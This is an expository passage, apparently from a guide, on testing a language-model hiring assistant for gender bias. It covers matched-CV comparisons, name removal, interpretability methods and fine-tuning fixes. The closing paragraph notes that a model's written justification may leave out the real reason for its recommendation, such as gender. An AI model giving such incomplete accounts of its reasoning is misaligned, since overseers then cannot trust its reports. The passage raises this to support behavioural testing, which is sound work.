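Suppose a company uses a language model to recommend applicants for interview, and an employee suspects that it favours men. No single recommendation can prove this, but the company can make two versions of each CV that differ only in the name and pronouns, then compare the results. If the model recommends 240 of 400 applicants (60%) in the male version and 200 (50%) in the female version, chance would rarely produce a gap that large. With only 40 CVs, the same percentages would mean 24 and 20 recommendations, a gap that chance could easily produce.

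The model should treat candidates with identical qualifications equally. Under this standard, the company doesn't have to decide what share of engineers ought to be women, and the model can keep its knowledge of the workforce. If the company fine-tuned the model on its own past hiring decisions, it should examine those decisions first, because they may be the source of the bias. Repeating a small fine-tuning run with corrected examples takes far less compute than retraining the whole model.

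If the bias comes from the original training, the company can remove names and pronouns from CVs before the model reads them. This removes cues that trigger the bias without risking damage to the model. It may not be enough, because a women's college or maternity leave also suggests the applicant's gender.

A recent interpretability method might help detect such cues. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions can reveal traits of a user that the model could infer from context, including gender. Applied to a CV without a name, the method might mention that the applicant is a woman. As with a probe, this would suggest that the information is present but not that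 it affects the recommendation. The company could then change the suspected cue, for example by replacing the women's college with a similar mixed one, and see whether the recommendation changes.

If a gap remains, the company can train the model to score both versions of each CV equally. It should then test the model on occupations and CV formats it left out of this training. It should also check that the model still scores better-qualified applicants higher, because a model that recommends people at random would pass the test for equal treatment.

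### Larger models

Developers can meet much of both requests without understanding the network's mechanisms, which remain poorly mapped in the largest models. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now focuses more on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on describing models at other levels of abstraction. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. A developer can't count on having a complete account soon, though these decisions don't prove that one is impossible.

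In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Cammarata argues that researchers wrongly concluded from early studies of an image model that networks pack unrelated concepts together. If Cammarata's working hypothesis is right, developers could inspect neurons in large models directly. They would still have to test what breaks when they change one, since a neuron with a clear meaning can contribute to both a stereotype and a correct answer.

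For now, developers of large models should treat the table's entries on location and form as hypotheses and rely more on tests that vary the prompt. These tests should measure the model's behavior, because its explanations may omit the real reason for what it does. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A hiring assistant's written justification could therefore omit gender even if gender affected the recommendation, but comparing its recommendations for matched CVs could still reveal the effect.
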